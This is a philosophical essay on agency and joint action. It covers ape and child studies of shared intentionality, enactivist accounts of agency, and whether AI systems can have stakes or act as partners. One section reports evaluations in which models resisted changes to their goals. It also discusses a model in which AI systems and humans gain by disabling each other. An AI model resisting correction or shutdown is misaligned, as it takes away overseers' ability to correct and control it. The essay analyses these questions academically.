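Tomasello says such a failure by an ape is informative if the ape passes a very similar test and young children pass both. Chimpanzees fail in this way when looking for hidden food. They find the food when an experimenter does something like lifting it slightly, but not when the same experimenter points to it, though human infants find it easy to follow the pointing. The experimenter was human in both tests, so having a human experimenter can't explain the difference.

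Tomasello thinks pointing is hard because its meaning depends on what two people know that they both know. If two hunters have agreed to make a spear and one of them points into the trees, the other looks for a suitable piece of wood. If they had been looking for berries, the same gesture would have meant something else. He thinks chimpanzees understand what others see and want but lack this kind of common ground.

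The children's behaviour in the 2006 experiment also has another possible explanation. A toddler who tugs at the adult's sleeve may want her partner back, or she may only want the toy to work again and have noticed that it works when the adult does his part. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2011), in *Collaborative Partner or Social Tool*, conceded that trying to re-engage a partner was a relatively weak criterion for a joint goal.

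Slightly older children provide better evidence. Three-year-olds will agree to work together on a task for two. They also protest if someone breaks such a commitment, according to Moll, Nichols and Mackey's (2020) account of Tomasello's theory in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*. A protest is much closer than a tug on the sleeve to what Gilbert means by joint commitment, because a child who protests treats her partner as having owed her something. By contrast, when chimpanzees hunt monkeys, one starts the chase and others join in, as emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* recounts from Tomasello's book. If they make a kill, they all grab what they can, and those who did none of the hunting may eat as well as those who did.

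### How bonobos take their leave

Later studies of apes have weakened the contrast with children. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes observations by Genty and colleagues of two captive bonobos, Lisa and Vic, who were grooming when they heard a distant noise. Both went to investigate, then exchanged looks and gestures and resumed the same roles, grooming the same parts of the body as before. Genty and colleagues suggested that the bonobos might be committed to grooming each other until both were ready to stop.

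Heesen and colleagues then interrupted bonobos on purpose. A keeper either called one animal's name or acted as if about to feed the whole group. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* reports that some bonobos communicated with their partners before breaking off, and did so more when the partner ranked above them or when the two weren't close. Most of us also take more care when leaving a conversation with our boss than with our sister. The researchers compare the bonobos' behavior to politeness, and suggest that bonobos may know that abandoning a partner has social consequences.

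*Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* applies the same idea to a much larger set of observations, covering 1,242 natural bouts of play and grooming. It treats joint commitment as a process that begins before an action and ends after it. Both bonobos and chimpanzees consistently exchanged looks or signals with their partners before they began and again before they left, much as the driver in the convoy flashes his lights before he pulls over.

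The driver signals out of commitment, but a bonobo may have other motives. She may take more care when leaving those who outrank her because she wants to avoid trouble, and she may be polite to those she doesn't know well because she can't count on their forgiveness. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* makes a similar point about Lisa and Vic, whose return to an activity may show only that they both enjoyed it. The usual sign of commitment is that a partner sacrifices something to keep the collaboration going.

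A more recent experiment is closer to the one with the toddlers. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025) describes a human experimenter playing tug-of-war with five adult chimpanzees, thirteen adult bonobos and five infant bonobos, then abruptly stopping. More than 60 per cent of the adults signalled to the experimenter on the first trial, with no difference between the groups. The infants seldom signalled, and none did so on the first trial.

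This undermines the claim that apes never try to re-engage a human partner, though it doesn't show that the adults felt committed, since they may only have wanted more tug-of-war. The chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment were few and young, and their age may partly explain why they didn't try to re-engage their partner. Moll and colleagues consider age a general problem in the field, because researchers often compare human infants with older apes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of species and age.

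### Raising the bar

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. According to Moll and colleagues, Tomasello has responded to such findings by locating human uniqueness in ever higher mental and social functions, most recently norms and accountability. Critics call this "raising the bar".

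The criticism isn't quite fair when applied to re-engagement, because Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello had called that test weak in 2011, years before the tug-of-war study. Replacing a test is also reasonable when something that clearly lacks the capacity could pass it. But the new test must apply to both species, so if only a sacrifice can show commitment, the toddlers in the 2006 study didn't show any either.

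Sacrifice isn't sufficient evidence of joint commitment anyway. Tomasello himself remarks that mammal mothers sacrifice for their offspring all the time, and they don't do so because of an agreement. A better test for what Gilbert describes is whether apes complain, and whether their complaints depend on what the partner agreed to. If an ape protested when a partner abandoned a hunt they had started together, but not when an animal that had never joined in stayed away, that would be good evidence for joint commitment in apes.

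If an ape were found to be capable of joint commitment, humans would not be the only agents with this capacity, but lizards and squirrels would still seem to be agents without it. The finding therefore would not show that agency requires the capacity. Finding that great apes lack it would be worse for the view that agency requires it, because animals that compare plans and investigate their own failures would then be among the agents that can't make joint commitments.

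### Hunting alone

An octopus typically hatches at about the time its mother dies, grows up without care, and hunts alone. Suppose it goes after a crab, the crab slips under a stone, and the octopus reaches in from the other side. It has changed its method to pursue the same goal. The bold social theorist holds that any intentional action requires the ability to act jointly with others and answer to them, and so must either show that the octopus has this ability or deny that it acts intentionally.

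Tomasello's sequence leaves out octopuses because it follows only the line that led to humans. When Carroll asked him about the first goals, he said of octopuses and insects, "I don't know about them." But the sequence does include other solitary animals. Squirrels hide their nuts without a partner, and adult orangutans, which spend most of their time alone, are among the apes he counts as rational agents.

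A social theorist can point out that a hermit lives alone but is still able to cooperate. But we credit the hermit with this ability because of how she grew up and what she would do if someone knocked at her door, and we have no comparable reason to credit an octopus with it. Even if an octopus sometimes hunted beside a fish, each catching what the other flushed out, this might only be coordination, not cooperation.

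The social theorist's other option is to deny that the octopus acts intentionally, perhaps on Davidson's ground that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. This is consistent, but it also excludes the squirrel, the ape and the baby who can't yet talk. The theorist would then need another word for what the octopus does when it reaches round the stone, since it doesn't catch the crab by accident. "Intentional action" would cover little more than what people with language do, so the bold claim would be almost the same as the cautious one about person-level agency. The octopus is no counterexample to the cautious claim, because it doesn't state its reasons to anyone.

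### Growing up among others

Humans depend on company much more than octopuses do, and infants smile and coo at others by two or three months. They become upset if an adult who has been responding to them suddenly keeps a blank face. Moll and colleagues conclude that infants already relate to people as "you", whereas Tomasello thinks children become full partners in this sense only at about three. A one-year-old who pulls her mother's hair doesn't apologise, because she sees nothing wrong with it. She seems able to address people and expect a response, but not yet to answer for what she does.

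Infants seem to pursue goals before they can share them. Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, holds that infants are goal-directed agents from birth, and that joint attention, in which a baby and an adult look at something together and both know they are doing so, emerges only at nine to twelve months. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) also treat infants' actions as goal-driven, but stress that these actions are adapted to a social world. A baby's first goals may therefore be largely about people, before she can share any goals with them.

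Bratman suggests that we could first explain how people share intentions about simple activities, then use that idea to explain conversation. Children do share attention before they can talk. But young children can struggle with strategy. In a study by Priewasser and colleagues that Moll and colleagues describe, children raced an opponent to fill a stick with beads. To win, they had to take beads from a pile that the opponent would also need. Children under four or five didn't understand this and used a different pile. So three-year-olds, who already protest at broken commitments, may still be unable to plan against a rival. Bratman can accept this, since he isn't describing how children develop. But it does suggest that human children don't start out like the planners he imagines, who are good at strategy but unable to share intentions.

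Tomasello argues for dependence on others by imagining a child who grows up on a desert island without other people. He thinks she might be able to tell which of two heaps is larger, but would not invent algebra or a language. A chimpanzee raised on the same island would end up not very different from her. If people raised both instead, the chimpanzee would still be pretty much a chimpanzee, but the child would learn to do all the things that human beings do.

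Nobody could ethically carry out this thought experiment. If Tomasello is right, Ayer's Crusoe, alone since infancy, would probably never have thought to cut a longer notch on every seventh day. But Ayer's argument requires only that such a person be possible, not that an actual child would develop that way. On Tomasello's account, the child on the island would still be an agent, with roughly the powers of an ape.

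It is less clear how much being with others changes the agency a child starts with. Moll and colleagues distinguish an additive view, on which the capacity to share goals is added to older capacities without changing them, from a transformative view, on which it reshapes all of human thinking. They read Tomasello as moving towards the transformative view, though not always firmly, but he told Carroll that humans "just add this one little twist".

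On the transformative view, even solitary planning is shaped by other people. Tomasello compares thinking to a jazz musician playing alone in his apartment, who learned the music from others and plays a genre and an instrument that others created. Tomasello also thinks that we can see one animal as a dog, a pet or a nuisance because we have had to deal with people who saw things differently. Self-control may also have social origins. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, Tomasello holds that children learn to regulate themselves by adopting rules and roles from their interactions with others. If so, Ruth can remind herself about the scaffolding partly because other people once reminded her about her coat.

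If so, self-government grows out of cooperation, but that doesn't mean it consists in cooperation. Tomasello says that the distinctively human abilities emerge "through, and only through," social and cultural activity of a human kind, but that activity could be needed to produce the abilities without being part of them. Moll and colleagues compare the capacity for joint attention to the muscles of the eye, which waste away without use. Yet if the muscles had somehow developed without use, they would still move the eye.

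No study of development can rule out such a different route, because researchers can study only people who grew up in the ordinary way, not the chance copy of the hermit. But a narrower ability, such as skill in pursuing a goal flexibly, can come from practice without a teacher. Chai and Railton report that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed human input. AlphaZero's only goal was to win a board game, and people had set that goal, so it is very different from Ruth.

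Evidence from child development could still give the social theorist limited support. If children who became better at seeing a plan from someone else's side also became better at criticising their own plans, and lost one skill whenever they lost the other, a single ability might well underlie both. It seems this can't be true of planning in general, because apes compare plans but, on Tomasello's view, don't share them. It might be true of stating and weighing reasons, which humans are the only animals known to do.

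### Building agents in the same order

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, proposes that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from how human agency evolved. Humans' animal ancestors had a series of distinct and increasingly complex architectures for agency before humans formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language.

Engineers built the lecturer's conference system in nearly the opposite order. They started with a model trained on the language people use to coordinate with one another, then gave it tools and tasks. Carroll observed that you couldn't explain to a squirrel that it needn't store nuts this year because you will feed it. The lecturer's software, by contrast, will stop looking for restaurants if she tells it that the conference dinner is off. But a system that can take in this kind of explanation may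 still fail at something a squirrel does well, such as checking whether its last action worked.

Evolution had to begin with simpler architectures because every ancestor had to survive with what it had. Engineers don't have that constraint, so the evolutionary sequence doesn't prove that an artificial agent must pass through the same stages, but it does give engineers a reason to test the lower levels separately. If the system tells the lecturer that it has moved a session, she can check whether it looked at the timetable afterwards and whether it tried another room when the first booking failed, before asking whether it shares her goal.

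AI systems also get most of their goals from people, which is why Cossette-Lefebvre denied that they are self-directed. Chai and Railton point out that natural agents can revise even their final goals. But a squirrel didn't choose to care about winter food either, and Tomasello still counts it as an agent because it decides for itself where to put a nut.

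## Must a partner have something at stake?

A squirrel that can't find its nuts may starve in winter. If the conference system forgets to book the main hall, the lecturer will be in trouble, but the software will run as before. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than who chose the goal. In their view, only something that can gain or lose by how things turn out can be a partner, or perhaps act at all.

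"Having a stake" can mean three things. A party has a *welfare stake* if its existence can go well or badly for it. It has *liability* if others can penalise it or lower its standing when it fails. It has an *interest in the undertaking* if it wants this particular project to succeed. The lecturer has all three. If the conference collapses, she will be miserable, her department will stop trusting her with money, and she will lose an event she has wanted for years.

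Many parties have one kind of stake without the others. A patient has a large welfare stake in her operation, but she isn't liable if the surgeon makes a mistake. A football supporter badly wants his team to win, but nobody can penalise him when it loses.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that he meant they have no sense of self, and so no sense that what happens to them diminishes or enlarges that self. Some of what people say makes sense only to someone who has felt guilt, shame or embarrassment. Haugeland concluded that understanding ordinary language requires feeling, not just processing information. He gave the example of a story that a translator couldn't put into German without seeing what was embarrassing about it.

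Suppose the chairman of a conference forgot a speaker's name last year, and this year she writes, "I'd be grateful if somebody else introduced me this time." A translator who missed the embarrassment might turn her message into a routine request about the timetable.

If Haugeland's argument is a prediction about what machines can do, it now looks wrong. Even *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which denies that language models are agents, accepts that they translate with attention to context and can explain jokes. But the argument may instead be about what it takes to mean something. If the conference system writes to the speaker that it is mortified about the mix-up, "mortified" may be well chosen even though nothing has happened to the system that the word could describe. On this reading, good translation by machines doesn't refute the argument, however good it gets.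 The argument then needs an account of what it would be for something to matter to a system, and "having a sense of self" doesn't tell us how to check whether a system has one.

### What a bacterium has to lose

Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves, have an account that doesn't start from feelings. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde drew three conditions for agency from what many definitions have in common.

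Individuality means that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemicals that maintain it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

Asymmetry means that an agent is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. This is hard to define in terms of energy or physical influence, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at which side changes the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its surroundings, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other.

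- dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q, during some limited time

The first two equations treat both sides alike, but the third holds only for the agent. When the diver tenses her legs and jumps, a change in her own state takes her from solid ground into free fall. Gravity then controls the fall, but she has already acted by jumping.

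Normativity means that an agent can succeed or fail by a norm of its own, which a planet moving under gravity cannot. A bacterium that keeps failing to reach sugar falls apart, so it ought to reach sugar for its own continued existence, whatever an observer would like it to do.

The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases, and how Barandiaran and Almendros later judged language models by the same conditions.

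| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the exchange? | Norm of its own? | Acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell in which osmosis happens to restore a healthy balance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
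| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which would run down without some of the others, and the network adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. Any living thing that does this is an agent, but the definition doesn't require life. Habits or patterns of brain activity could also form a network that sustains itself. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this kind of agency from the first cells to human self-government.

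This account makes a stake essential to agency without making agency social. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent gets its identity from a community or an observer, because the observer would then need another observer, and so on without end. An octopus on its own qualifies as an agent, and so does a bacterium. A bacterium may have its whole existence at stake, but it can't make promises, so a welfare stake is clearly not enough to make something a partner, though it might still be necessary.

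According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the individuality condition because people build, power and maintain it. It is also unclear whether we should be judging the text passing through it, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes. The model fails the normativity condition because nothing threatens it and the measure of error that shaped it in training came from outside. It partly meets the asymmetry condition when engineers let it use tools and feed its output back into itself.

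Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never notices them unprompted. This evidence is weaker than it was because, as they acknowledge, engineers now build self-checking into many models. They could reply that the trainers put the checking there too, but their objection would then depend on the claim that a norm belongs to whoever installed it, rather than on what the model fails to do.

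### Whose goals are they?

A functional theorist can answer that the conference system does have something to lose, because it has goals. If the conference collapses, the system has failed to achieve what it was working towards.

The rewards used in training don't give a model a stake, though some people think they do. The model doesn't receive a reward. A reward is a number that determines how the training program alters the model, so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Rewards can explain how a system came to have its goals, but that training is over by the time the lecturer uses the software, so the model loses nothing if it makes a bad booking.

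The usual objection to counting an artificial system's goals as a stake is that they belong to its designers. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leave out the question "whose goals?" The answer can't depend just on where a goal came from, since evolution gave the squirrel its interest in nuts. Enactivists can say that the squirrel will die if it stops looking for food, and its goals will end with it. The squirrel's goal therefore helps to keep the squirrel alive, whereas booking halls doesn't maintain the conference system.

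In a way, though, booking software does have something at stake, because the manufacturer will withdraw it if it keeps losing bookings. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) consider a similar point about earlier experiments with simulated creatures. The designer's criterion removed the creatures that did badly, but the creatures did not appreciate this. That description seems fair, but a bacterium presumably doesn't appreciate its danger either. It only adjusts what it does as conditions get better or worse for it. The fairer test is whether a system responds to threats to its own continuation.

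Some systems may have begun to protect themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite evaluations in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. But a system may protect itself only because it can't reach a goal otherwise. Similarly, the hermit takes good care of her ladder because she needs it, which doesn't show that losing it would be bad for the ladder. Resistance is evidence that a system is pursuing some outcome, but not that being shut down would be bad for the system.

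### Machines that have to look after themselves

Man and Damasio propose building machines that have something of their own to lose. Living bodies keep conditions such as temperature and chemistry within the limits that life requires, which biologists call homeostasis. Man and Damasio think that feelings are how a creature with a mind registers its success or failure at this, and that a machine which regulated itself similarly might acquire an equivalent of feeling. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* points out that a robot has no need to look after itself while people keep it in working order. Man and Damasio therefore suggest making robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it.

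In 2022, Man and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale. They trained a network to recognise pictures of the ten digits and made its capacity to learn depend on what it saw. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the program identified a digit and compared two versions of the network on recent examples, one with the learning rate the digit would produce and one with the rate unchanged. It then kept whichever rate gave more accurate answers. If the network mistook a 2 for a 7, it could misjudge how accepting the digit would affect its learning rate.

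The researchers also kept changing the rules by swapping the labels of two digits. When they made no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the highest rate, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the self-regulating network kept improving. The researchers used only two sets of simple pictures and didn't compare their method with the standard ones for adjusting a learning rate.

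This shows that a learner can benefit when its ability to learn depends on its own judgements, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has a stake. Man and colleagues criticise earlier designs in which the designer told a system to keep some arbitrary number within limits, but they too decided which digits would raise the learning rate, and they wrote the rule for choosing between the two versions. Nothing the network does can damage that rule. This is a serious fault on the enactive definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that regulation has to come from the organisation of the whole system, because a separate part that applies a fixed norm amounts to an outside constraint. Also, a network with a bad learning rate learns poorly, but it doesn't fall apart like a starving bacterium.

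If the larger proposal succeeded, it would give the machine a welfare stake, or at least an existence it had to maintain. It wouldn't give the machine liability or any interest in somebody else's project. A robot concerned first with its own safety might put down its end of a table it was helping to carry if the stairs looked slippery. Man and Damasio hope to prevent this by linking the robot's feelings to those of others, and their two rules for robots are to feel good and to feel empathy. The second rule matters far more for partnership, but they have done less to show how to build it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that an agent with norms of its own could adopt other people's norms but could also revolt, so present models' lack of norms of their own may be a safety feature.

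A partner probably doesn't need an existence it could lose, either. If the walker at the hermit's door couldn't die, feel hunger or be hurt, he could still agree to hold the ladder, hold it all afternoon, and apologise if he let go. An enactivist could say that he has another identity to maintain, as a man who keeps his word. But that stake comes from his commitments, and he didn't need to be vulnerable to make them.

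### What can blame take away?

Promises can seem empty when the person making them has nothing to lose. When a caterer promises a lecturer lunch for sixty people, she relies on him partly because she could demand her money back and because he would find it harder to get work if he let her down. Without these risks, his promise might be only a report of what he currently expects to do. Blame also seems to require someone who can lose something. When the lecturer blames the caterer, she withdraws some of her trust and expects him to mind. She can shout at a vending machine that has kept her coins, but nothing she could withdraw would make any difference to it. Fenoglio goes further and holds that being liable to sanctions is part of what it is to make a commitment.

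But a promise can be binding even when there is no penalty for breaking it. Suppose a dying woman promises an old friend that the letter she is leaving with her solicitor won't mention his secret. If she breaks the promise, he will find out only after her death, when she can't be penalised or mind what people say. He would still be right to feel wronged. He trusted her because he knew her. The lecturer has never met the caterer, so she needs some other assurance, and his liability provides it.

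A penalty also has to take away something the party has a use for. A fine wouldn't trouble a hermit who never spends money. Barring the conference system from signing contracts would limit what it could do, but this would be a penalty only if the system had aims that signing them served. Liability therefore works only on a party with aims. This doesn't settle whether the party must also have feelings.

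A partner may not need to have anything at stake. Suppose the lecturer's contract is with a catering company and no lunch arrives. She can claim a refund from the company, sue it, and warn her colleagues against it, but the company itself doesn't feel ashamed. One might object that the stake really belongs to its owners and employees, who can feel things. But shareholders normally stand to lose only what they invested, so the company's debts aren't simply theirs. And the company would still owe her lunch even if everyone who worked on the contract had left by the day of the conference.

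The objection is also right that being liable doesn't by itself make a party careful. Fines change what companies do because managers worry about money and their jobs. If a company had no people left who cared about anything, a court might still be able to take its money, but the prospect of losing it wouldn't make the company more careful. So a party can be liable without feelings of its own, although in every familiar case someone with feelings responds to the threat on its behalf. Software without such people behind it would have to respond because of its own aims.

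The company example also helps clarify the idea that partners count for each other as more than a means. The lecturer can pay the company's invoice even if the company has lost its records and will never ask for the money. She then respects its claim, whether or not a company has any moral status.

### Contracts for machines

According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties. They are property, and their owners may copy, alter or destroy them.

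Salib and Goldstein doubt that the law could control the AI systems that concern them by giving those systems duties and punishing breaches. They have in mind future systems with very roughly human ability, long-term plans and goals that partly differ from ours. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that can reason about people's incentives will already expect to be shut down and replaced, so threatening it with shutdown adds little. In their model, humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

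A legal right not to be switched off probably wouldn't solve this problem. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as the systems grew more capable, and it would help the systems about as much as it hurt people. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. People might, for example, give a system computing power to use as it liked in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain, and each would have a reason to keep the other around for the next exchange.

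A system has something to lose by cheating only if it expects future exchanges. Suppose it gains 3 from each honest exchange, or 10 by cheating once, after which nobody will deal with it again. If every exchange has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, staying honest gains it 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 on average, so cheating would leave it worse off. If its owner may well delete it soon, and the chance of another exchange is only 50 per cent, staying honest gains it 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6 on average, so it gains more by cheating.

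The proposal would make the system liable, because a court could take its property and other people could refuse to deal with it. It would also let the system complain when we defaulted, as partnership requires. It wouldn't give the system a welfare stake, and Salib and Goldstein don't assume that the systems would be conscious. It also wouldn't make the system care about any particular undertaking beyond what it gained from the exchange, but many business partnerships work well enough without that further concern.

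The law would also have to settle whom to penalise, since a system might exist in millions of copies. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count such systems, though they think copies that shared their goals and could coordinate might best count as one decision-maker. A fine would be useless if a system could avoid it by moving its goals into a new copy with a clean record. A public register could help, as it does with companies. But no court could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a case.

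### The surveyor who doesn't care about the house

Before they start painting, Ruth and Sam hire a surveyor to check the roof timbers. He doesn't care what happens to their house. But if he says the timbers are sound without going into the loft, Ruth and Sam can complain to him, claim compensation and report him to his professional body. They can hold him to his part in the survey even though he has no interest in its purpose.

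The surveyor can do what Ruth and Sam need from him without getting anything out of it. Someone who thinks partners need an interest in the undertaking could reply that the relevant undertaking is the survey, which he wants to finish because he wants his fee. But suppose he has already been paid, is retiring tomorrow, and finds roofs boring. He goes into the loft because he said he would. Ruth and Sam have no grounds for complaint. They need him to remain set on doing his part until it is done or they release him, which is close to what Levesque and colleagues ask of the drivers in the convoy.

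His indifference matters when something happens that nobody planned for. From the loft window he notices that the chimney next door is leaning towards their garden. His instructions cover only the roof timbers, so he may say nothing, whereas a friend helping with the house would have told them at once. People can't list everything that might go wrong, and the less they can specify, the more they need a partner who wants the whole project to succeed.

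By this standard the conference system sometimes does better than the surveyor. It rearranged the session after a cancelled flight, though nobody had told it to expect one. The software would drop the conference as soon as the lecturer told it to, but this doesn't show that the interest is really hers, because the surveyor would also go home if his clients cancelled the survey. A more important difference is that the surveyor had his own aims to weigh against his clients'. He could have turned the job down because he preferred other work or thought the loft unsafe. A system that pursues whatever goal appears in its instructions hasn't accepted the goal in this sense. It would be more like the surveyor if it sometimes refused because of steady aims that it weighed against the request.

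### Which stakes could a machine have?

AI systems currently lack legal liability, but legislation could change this. Liability would have little effect on a system that kept no record of its penalties or didn't adjust its behaviour to avoid them. Engineers would have to build the abilities to do both, unless the system already had them.

Current AI agents have a functional interest in an undertaking, since they work towards its success and change their methods when something goes wrong. This interest usually lasts only as long as the task. Whether this interest is the system's own is still in dispute, but the example of the bored surveyor shows that a partner can do its part without a personal reason to want the result.

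The conference system doesn't have to work to keep itself in existence. If the lecturer stops it on Friday, she can restart it a month later from the same record, which she couldn't do with a squirrel. Whether anything could *feel* good or bad to it is a separate question. Barandiaran and Almendros report widespread academic agreement that language models aren't conscious or sentient, though that agreement doesn't prove they aren't.

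They also think that systems built like today's language models might never meet some of the stronger requirements, such as having a living body. This would rule out only that kind of design, because the definition they apply doesn't require life. Requiring a partner to have a metabolism would exclude all software, but it would also exclude the catering company, which the lecturer can hold to its promise of lunch.

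## Can AI systems act jointly with people and with one another?

When the lecturer plans the programme with the conference system, she is the only person involved, unlike when she plans a menu with the caterer's manager. Philosophers disagree about whether she and the software are doing something together or she is just using it.

On a strict view, whether AI systems can act jointly depends on what we mean by acting "together". Defenders of this view sort our dealings with machines by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people worked out in advance everything the machine might do.

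| | Shared goal? | Did people anticipate everything the machine might do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Perhaps | A virus scanner pauses when its user needs the computer's full power |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by a person | Yes | A robot holds a panel in place while a worker fastens it |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by a person | No | A rover finds its own way across an unknown planet |
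| Social partnership | Perhaps | Doesn't apply between people | Ruth and Sam paint their house |

"Cooperation" has a narrower meaning here than usual. On the strict view, a machine that collaborates or cooperates with us acts jointly with us in an undemanding sense and is a partner in a weak sense, but only beings that are roughly equal can be social partners.

The rover comes from a thought experiment. Its designers know almost nothing about the planet, so they build it to learn by trial and error. It runs on solar power, but it starts taking a long, wavy route through the shadow of a mountain. When the scientists try to steer it into the sunlight, it warns them that the sunlit route is worse. They let it carry on, and months later they discover previously unknown energy fields there, and that the sunlit route would have drained the rover's power.

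The scientists couldn't have made this discovery without the rover, and nobody had programmed it to look for energy fields. Defenders of the strict view accept that the rover helped create new knowledge, but say it did so unknowingly, because only the scientists understood what its detours meant.

On one view, a social partner must be something we can treat as an end in itself. People do betray their partners, but this counts as betrayal only because we expect a partner to treat us as more than a means. We can't have this relationship with a hammer, however fond of it we are, so it depends on what the other party is as well as on how we feel about it. Children and working animals can be social partners without being able to reason about morality, but on this view present machines can't be, because they aren't conscious.

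This requires more than partnership as we have understood it, since the catering company can be the lecturer's partner even if a company is not an end in itself. It also leaves open whether the lecturer and a machine can carry out a plan together.

### Does joint action have to be felt?

Defenders of the strict view also argue that most theories of joint action presuppose consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be each agent. They make an exception for accounts like Bratman's, which define joint action by what each party intends. Engineers favour these accounts because they can program them. A robot can keep separate models of itself and the person it is working with, estimate what that person intends, knows and can do, and plan its movements accordingly.

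Searle and Tuomela hold that acting together requires intending in the "we" form. Defenders of the strict view ask how "we intend" could differ from "I intend" except in how it feels, and one answer is that people can also reason differently. Suppose the lecturer is meeting the main speaker at a station with two entrances, one heated and one freezing, and neither has a phone. If she asks "Where should I go?", the answer depends on where he will go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. If each of them asks "Where should *we* go?", the answer is obviously the heated entrance, and each can then do their part.

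Game theorists call this team reasoning, and a program could do it too. It may not be everything Searle meant by a we-intention, but it shows that reasoning in terms of "we" can change what agents do without affecting how anything feels.

The case against joint commitment in machines is that they would lack the "inner affirmation" of someone who makes a promise. But on Gilbert's account, people commit themselves by openly expressing their readiness, so someone who agrees to a meeting while thinking about lunch still has to attend. The account may require a real readiness to express, which software might lack. Whether software has it depends on what states the software has, and pointing out that it feels nothing isn't enough to settle that. Defenders of the strict view also seem inconsistent, because they say that collaboration between people and machines doesn't involve joint commitments,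 but later say that it requires them and that software can model them.

Their claim is more convincing for theories that define shared intention by the feelings that connect people. Szanto, who draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, has a particularly demanding theory. People must first be able to experience one another as conscious, which he thinks they can do directly, as when we see anger in someone's flushed face. This gives them a sense of living in the same world, which they need to communicate, and only then can they form a group with a common goal. A robot that inferred from the temperature and our expressions that we were hot and thirsty wouldn't be experiencing us as conscious in this direct way.

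Suppose the lecturer and a colleague abroad have edited a journal by e-mail for ten years, arguing about articles and covering for each other during holidays. If she then learned that the colleague had never had any conscious experiences, the journal would still contain the compromises they had reached, and it would be odd to say that she had edited it by herself. But she might feel that she had been alone the whole time, and the discovery would change what kind of relationship they had had. This suggests that consciousness matters more to friendship, and perhaps to partnership, than to joint action.

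So only some of these theories clearly presuppose consciousness. The others require agents to have intentions, reason in a certain way or commit themselves, and we would need a further argument to show that only conscious beings can do these things.

### Junior participants

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby defend a minimal kind of joint action with machines. They first reject two reasons for thinking it impossible. One is Davidson's view that an agent can't have intentions one at a time. On this view, nobody can intend to pour a cup of coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid, knowing what pouring is, and so on. Strasser and Wilby answer that infants and animals seem to take part in joint actions without so many related beliefs. They also find it implausible that a growing child jumps from having no intentions to having a complete system of them.

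The other reason is Searle's view that mental states are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby answer that living things may be only one kind of agent. This is fair, but refuting two arguments that machines can't act jointly doesn't show that any machine can, and the conference system may not have a mind even if one is possible in silicon.

Strasser's *From tools to social agents* (2020) looks for the minimum conditions an artificial partner must meet, including some form of agency and the ability to coordinate. The two partners can meet these conditions in different ways. As Strasser (2024) points out, philosophers tend to describe ideal cases that are rare in everyday life, and so leave out children, animals and machines.

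However, Bratman's theory requires both parties to intend the result. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can do this in the required sense, because people give it its goals and it can't reconsider them. They therefore recommend what they call the AI-stance, in which we treat a machine as fully rational about means, perhaps so expert that we can defer to it completely, but expect nothing from it about ends.

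This description fits a satnav very well, since it has far more information than the driver about how to reach the airport but plays no part in deciding whether she should fly. But we would ordinarily say that she uses the satnav, so Strasser and Wilby need something more to distinguish joint action from using a sophisticated tool. They mention learning and responding to people, which help, but a satnav could also learn which roads she dislikes.

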